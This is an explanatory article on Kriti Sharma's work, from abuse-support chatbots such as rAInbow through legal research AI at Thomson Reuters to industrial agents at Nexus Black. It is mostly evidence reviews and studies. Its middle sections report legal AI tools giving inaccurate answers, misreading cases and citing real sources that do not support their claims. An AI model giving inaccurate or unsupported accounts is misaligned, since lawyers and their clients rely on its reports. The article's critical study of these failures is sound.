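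The most awkward result was that 93% of users were male. Women made up 6.8%, compared with 22% of Facebook users in India. The foundation had designed the bot partly to advance the health and rights of women and girls, but it reached very few of them. Men need sex education too, and many asked sincere questions, but a few asked which tablets they could give to girls who refused sex. Because the developers regularly retrained the bot on users' messages, Wang and colleagues warned that the imbalance could introduce gender bias. Sharma's advice to give AI diverse experiences to learn from is hard to follow when the data comes only from people who choose to use the bot.

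The Dr Sneha chatbot was also a hard case for Sharma's rule that AI should not pretend to be human. It introduced itself as a doctor who worked in a hospital, then asked users to choose an option meant to make sure they knew it was a chatbot. Some still asked to meet Dr Sneha in person or asked for her WhatsApp number.

Chayn, a non-profit for survivors of abuse, had a more serious version of this problem with its chatbot, Little Window. It took the bot offline in April 2020 after reading the chat logs, according to *Resisting Humanization* (2026). Many distressed users thought they were talking to a person, although Chayn had told them they weren't. Hussain and Spencer, who both worked at Chayn, describe the decision as the end of a three-year pilot. A year later, the makers of rAInbow named Chayn as a prospective partner for a British version. Their own bot, Bo, was "friendly and empathetic".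 Chayn's experience suggests that honest labelling, though necessary, doesn't always work on people in distress.

### Whether chatbots help survivors

rAInbow won a UNESCO Netexplo award in 2019, which TechGist Africa reported, and the Southern African final of a competition for justice start-ups, according to Disrupt Africa's *Chatbot tackling gender based violence wins HiiL's SA Innovating Justice Challenge* (2019). The awards show that judges liked the idea. Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of whether rAInbow's users reached a service or became safer.

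This is a common gap. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* (Bailo, Carsana and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and other papers on AI tools for the first stage of support. Sixteen covered technical development or plans, and eleven went as far as user feedback, audits or interviews. None followed people through to a service while monitoring for harm. The review did not cover rAInbow, but its search left out organisations' own reports, where a small charity project is most likely to appear.

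Better evidence supports the idea behind rAInbow, that some people will tell a machine what they wouldn't tell a person. In *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, European survivors valued anonymity and freedom from judgement. One Finnish woman said that a bot would never tell a victim to "try to get along", as a counselling clinic and a church deaconess both would.

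Vogt and colleagues interviewed 80 survivors in five countries and found most of them positive about a chatbot for domestic violence, though they still preferred people. The interviewees advised designers to begin with open questions and avoid the word "violence", which fits what Soul City learned from rAInbow. In a separate German survey, 669 people who tried AinoAid rated its perceived safety highest among its features, though feeling safe while using a website is different from being safe at home. They wanted it to understand them better, remember what they had said and link directly to services. The team that developed AinoAid ran both studies.

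A chatbot trial in South Africa measured violence itself. In *Effects of digital chatbot on gender attitudes*, De Filippo, Bellatin and colleagues (2023) recruited 19,643 women aged 18 to 24 through Facebook and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group only answered quizzes, one used a chatbot about sexual health, and two used ChattyCuz, a WhatsApp bot about relationships, either as a game or as a drama in voice notes. Three months later, 56% of women in the game group reported partner violence in the past month, compared with 62% in the quiz-only group. If the game caused the difference, it spared about one woman in 17 partner violence that month. The drama improved attitudes to gender but had no effect on violence.

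That last result is a reason for caution about rAInbow, which relied heavily on stories, but the comparison is indirect. ChattyCuz taught relationship skills to young women in general, while rAInbow was meant to help victims find support. About 41% of participants also dropped out before the trial measured attitudes four days in. Still, the trial had a comparison group and found that 4.5% of the sample had used a link to a trained counsellor, and no such figures exist for rAInbow.

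Newer chatbots for survivors use large language models, which generate their own replies. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) reports that the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends one called Ruth. For the study, experts graded single answers from four models to 193 survivors' questions. This method can't test whether a model detects abuse that emerges gradually.

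In June and July 2026, Peart, Hafner and Rocher tested how six general-purpose models respond to hints of distress, in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). They wrote nine scenarios, three of them about domestic abuse, in which a user gives five such hints while asking for everyday help. The hints came either in one message or spread over 21 turns. Support workers set the minimum acceptable response. GPT-5.5 met that standard in 59% of conversations when the hints came together but only 3% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 97% to 87%. The researchers tested the models without the extra safety systems that companies add to their apps, so the apps may do better.

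These results suggest that a dedicated service has a lasting advantage because its users have already chosen to talk about a relationship when they write something like "something doesn't feel right" to rAInbow. A general assistant has to detect the problem within an unrelated request, such as one for a recipe.

rAInbow is probably no longer available to users. In 2021 its makers were seeking funding for a three-year British project to reach 300,000 women. civictech.africa's *rAInbow* entry dates from March 2022. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *rAInbow* entry, modified in March 2026, lists the project as active, but it links to an archived copy of the website from 2022 and gives a total of 300,000 conversations, which rAInbow had passed within a year of its launch.

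## Statements on AI in legal and industrial work

rAInbow gave victims replies that people had written in advance. The products that Sharma went on to sell at Thomson Reuters and IFS use generative AI, which writes its own text on request, so nobody checks an answer before the customer sees it. Most of her public statements about this technology come from interviews and articles in which she was also promoting her employer's products. That doesn't make them false, but it makes outside tests worth more than her word.

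### What Sharma told lawyers

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions and statutes, and Practical Law, a library of guidance written by its own lawyers. Sharma's case for the company's AI rested on these collections. Soon after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, she said in The In-House Lawyer's *Legal tech* that Thomson Reuters could make lawyers efficient "with confidence, because we are grounded in trusted content". The article ends with a promotion for Thomson Reuters products. According to the hosts' notes for the podcast The Geek in Review, she said that AI should augment lawyers' skills, not automate their work completely, and that grounding reduces hallucinations, in which a model presents a false statement as fact or cites a source that does not support its claim.

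She was more careful in Attorney at Law Magazine's *Thomson Reuters CLPO Kriti Sharma on the Future of Legal AI*, another 2023 interview about the company's products. The interviewer had polled hundreds of lawyers, and nearly all said they avoided AI because of a court brief in which ChatGPT had cited fictitious cases. "So, no more fake citations," the interviewer remarked. Sharma didn't address this, and later said that there was still "a lot of work to do" on hallucinations.

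Sharma called for regulation in both interviews. She wanted people with diverse backgrounds to help write rules on transparency, bias and accuracy, and she expected the rules to build trust and so "help drive industry adoption". She went further than in her 2017 evidence to the Lords, where she had relied mainly on company boards. For the legal profession, she proposed that regulators, the Law Society, law firms and technology suppliers work out an approach together, which would give Thomson Reuters a role in writing the rules for its own products.

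She also continued to campaign for women in the field. In March 2024, Thomson Reuters' own blog, Legal Current, summarised her call for more female role models in technology and better support for women seeking careers in AI. On the podcast, as in her TED talk, she argued that more varied developers and data would make the products less biased. But a mixed team wouldn't obviously stop a model from misreading a case, which turned out to be the main problem with Westlaw's tool.

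### How grounding works

The usual method of grounding is retrieval-augmented generation. It has three steps:

1. Software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the user's question, by keyword or by similarity of meaning.
2. It gives those passages to the model along with the question.
3. The model drafts an answer from them, with citations that the user can open.

Without grounding, a model answers from what it retained in training. Grounding gives it sources to draw on, but it can still choose the wrong source or misread what it finds.

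*Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 Stanford-led study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, found both kinds of failure in commercial tools. When asked whether a judge should dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence. Lexis+ AI, from rival LexisNexis, described an old rule on searching cars as good law and cited the case that overturned it. Westlaw's tool found the right Supreme Court case on repaying a fraudulent loan, then reported the opposite of what the court decided.

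The researchers also noticed Westlaw's tool repeating points from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspected that it added citations after writing the text and left out any case Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations omitted the sources of the claims most likely to be false.

### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a mistaken premise.

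An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. An accurate answer had to be correct and properly sourced. An incomplete one failed to address the question or gave no source for its main points.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
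| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI, Westlaw's tool and Lexis+ AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database, so having one helped. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because many of its answers were incomplete. It hallucinated in nearly half of its complete answers, about the same rate as Westlaw's tool and roughly twice that of Lexis+ AI.

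The causes of the hallucinations are directly relevant to Sharma's argument about trusted content. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI but only 20% in Westlaw's tool, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them, a problem that better content can't fix.

LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free", which could be true only if hallucination is defined narrowly, in the sense that the links led to real documents. A lawyer can discover an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one to find out that it doesn't support the point. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender complains that the Westlaw and Lexis tools cite real cases that don't support the point.

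### The company's reply

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), it then objected that Practical Law was not meant for researching cases and statutes and that AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". It gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, which they tested from 23 to 27 May. The tool was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

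Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied on Legal Current that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer had settled their disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never asked. He also pointed out that a notice on the product's home page had warned users about inaccuracies since launch.

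The choice of questions may well explain some of the gap. Magesh and colleagues made their questions deliberately hard and did not present their figures as the error rate in everyday use. But the tools did best on the oddest-looking questions, those with a mistaken premise, and hallucinations were also common in general legal research. Dahn's post doesn't include the company's questions or grades, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure.

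Dahn had earlier said that grounding "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", in an interview discussed in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The two figures are consistent only if "hallucination" means an invented source and not any error. In August, Dahn's *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) proposed the terms "errors" or "inaccuracies" instead, because many people define hallucination that narrowly. The suggestion is sensible, but under the narrow definition "nearly zero" is a much smaller promise than a customer might have understood.

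Even at 90% accuracy, lawyers have a lot to check. If errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Dahn made the accuracy claims, but Sharma was in charge of the company's legal technology products at the time.

### Tests since 2025

By the time Magesh and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in 2025, their results described old products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates the August 2025 version of Thomson Reuters' assistant CoCounsel.

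CoCounsel did take part in a comparison by the testing company Vals AI that February. The seven tasks, listed in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), included summarising documents and building chronologies but not researching case law. Vals tested legal research in October, but Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

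The October results are still relevant to Sharma's claims. Three specialist legal tools and ChatGPT answered 210 questions with 79% to 81% accuracy, while lawyers working without AI scored 71%. The Stanford study did not compare AI tools with lawyers. The specialist tools were no more accurate than ChatGPT on average, but they scored 76% to its 70% for source quality, so in this test the benefit of trusted content was limited to the citations. Lawyers did better than the AI tools on about a third of the question types, especially those that required close interpretation, which supports Sharma's view that AI should augment lawyers.

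*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reported a worse result for Westlaw. The researchers put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law to tools advertised as able to survey the law of all fifty states. Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool was heavily biased towards answering yes, and about half of its yes answers were wrong. It also limited queries to 300 characters, so the researchers had to leave out most of the context they gave the other systems.

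Their own research tool scored 83%, or 92% after they corrected mistakes in the government survey that served as the answer key. They didn't fully correct the commercial products' scores in the same way, but on three sample questions, 5 of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw's tool turned out to be right. If that share held across all the questions, the tool's accuracy would rise only to about 62%. The test covers one difficult area of law and a different Westlaw product from the one in the Stanford study, so it can't show whether AI-Assisted Research has improved.

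beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the federal appeals court in *U.S. v. Farris* found errors in a brief that counsel had prepared with CoCounsel. The case shows that a lawyer using a grounded tool can still file mistakes, despite the company's advice to check the tool's output, though one brief can't establish an error rate.

Newer models have not removed the problem either. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight research systems, none of them commercial legal products, built from standard search methods and four language models. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the body of law.

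Their best system, which used GPT-5, hallucinated only 1.5% of its claims on European data protection law, but an average answer contained about 18 claims. If each claim independently has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 18 claims has about a 24% chance (1 − 0.985¹⁸) of containing at least one error. The researchers found errors in 20% of answers. Westlaw's longer answers probably hurt it in the Stanford test for the same reason. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

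### Nexus Black

In 2025, Sharma moved from law to heavy industry, and her focus shifted from AI research assistants towards AI agents. When IFS appointed her, she called generative AI "just the starting line" and said the real opportunity lay in agentic AI for specific industries. Nexus Black doesn't train its own models, and its main product, Resolve, runs on Anthropic's Claude. Resolve reads equipment photographs, sensor data and plant diagrams to help engineers find faults.

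The fullest account of Resolve is Anthropic's *IFS Nexus Black builds industrial AI with Claude*, a customer story that serves as advertising for both companies. It reports that Resolve leads to faults being fixed 25% faster but doesn't explain how this was measured. It also gives the project team's forecast that the distiller William Grant & Sons will save £8.4 million a year at one Scottish site once the system is in routine use.

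In an interview linked to an IFS event, the energy magazine OGN asked Sharma whether Nexus Black could get a system running in about three weeks. She replied, "That's right, exactly three weeks." But she added that in that time her team tackles a few high-value problems, provided that the customer supplies the data, and doesn't necessarily give the system to the whole workforce.

In the customer story, Sharma says that failing to build AI "safety-first" in these industries puts lives at risk. The story also describes agents that handle a repair from diagnosis and ordering parts to the final check. Ordering the wrong part wastes money, but wrongly passing a repair as finished could hurt someone, so it matters which steps wait for a person's approval. Anthropic's account doesn't specify them. Sharma had asked other organisations the same question in her Chatham House interview.

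### Retiring workers and their successors

Sharma (2026) wrote in *AI will infiltrate the industrial workforce in 2026*, a January commentary for Fortune, that "neither human or machine should be left to their own devices" and that AI should have a supporting role. Fortune identified her as the head of Nexus Black, which sells the kind of system she recommends.

Her main subject was the knowledge lost when workers retire. Experienced technicians may be able to diagnose a failing motor by its sound or know the quirks of a 60-year-old machine, but they have rarely written this down in one place. Sharma wants AI to capture what they know, combine it with maintenance records and sensor data, and use it to train their successors. She estimates that industry has one to two years to do this before all of that knowledge is lost.

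She cites no source for that estimate and shows no calculation. She writes in her article that mass retirement will open up at least 3.8 million jobs, but a deadline can't be calculated from that total without knowing when people will retire. If a company's 100 experienced technicians retire evenly over ten years, 80 of them will still be at work after two years. The deadline is realistic for a plant where the only person who understands a crucial machine is about to leave. Sharma is right that such plants exist, and their managers have good reason to act now, but the same deadline doesn't apply to the whole industrial economy.

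The proposal also has a practical difficulty. AI can quickly organise existing records, which is the strength Sharma describes in most detail, but someone must first record what the technician knows. That means getting the technician to explain what the failing motor sounds like, or recording the sound alongside the eventual diagnosis. An apprentice working next to the technician could learn some of this without AI.

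Sharma is optimistic that AI "won't hollow out the industrial workforce". Her optimism is reasonable if employers can't replace the people who retire, because software is then more likely to fill gaps than to push people out. But she offers no figures on hiring or pay. Her evidence is a 16% rise in enrolment on vocational programmes at community colleges in 2025, which suggests that young people want these jobs. The rise doesn't show that AI attracted them or that employers will hire them.

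She had offered lawyers a similar reassurance in 2023: "AI won't replace your job, but someone who knows how to use AI will." This advice is about who keeps the jobs, not how many remain. If one lawyer with AI can do the work of two, a firm may need only one of the two, even if both use AI well.

The October 2025 test gives some reason for concern about beginners in law, because firms often give research to junior staff. The AI tools were more accurate than the lawyers and answered in seconds or minutes, compared with an average of about 23 minutes for the lawyers. The test measured performance on a task, not effects on employment. Its results apply poorly to a technician's physical work, such as climbing a transmission pole and replacing a part, but are more relevant to the diagnostic half of the job, which Resolve is meant for.

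Training may be the harder problem. In the Fortune article, Sharma asks why a junior worker should spend years learning by doing if software can answer in seconds, and she replies that industry needs workers who understand the equipment as well as use AI. Yet she told OGN that she didn't see skills as an obstacle to adopting AI, because using the new tools is as simple as asking a question. Both can be true, since using Resolve is easier than knowing when it is wrong. A company that relies on it would still need to have trainees diagnose faults on their own while experienced colleagues remain to correct them.
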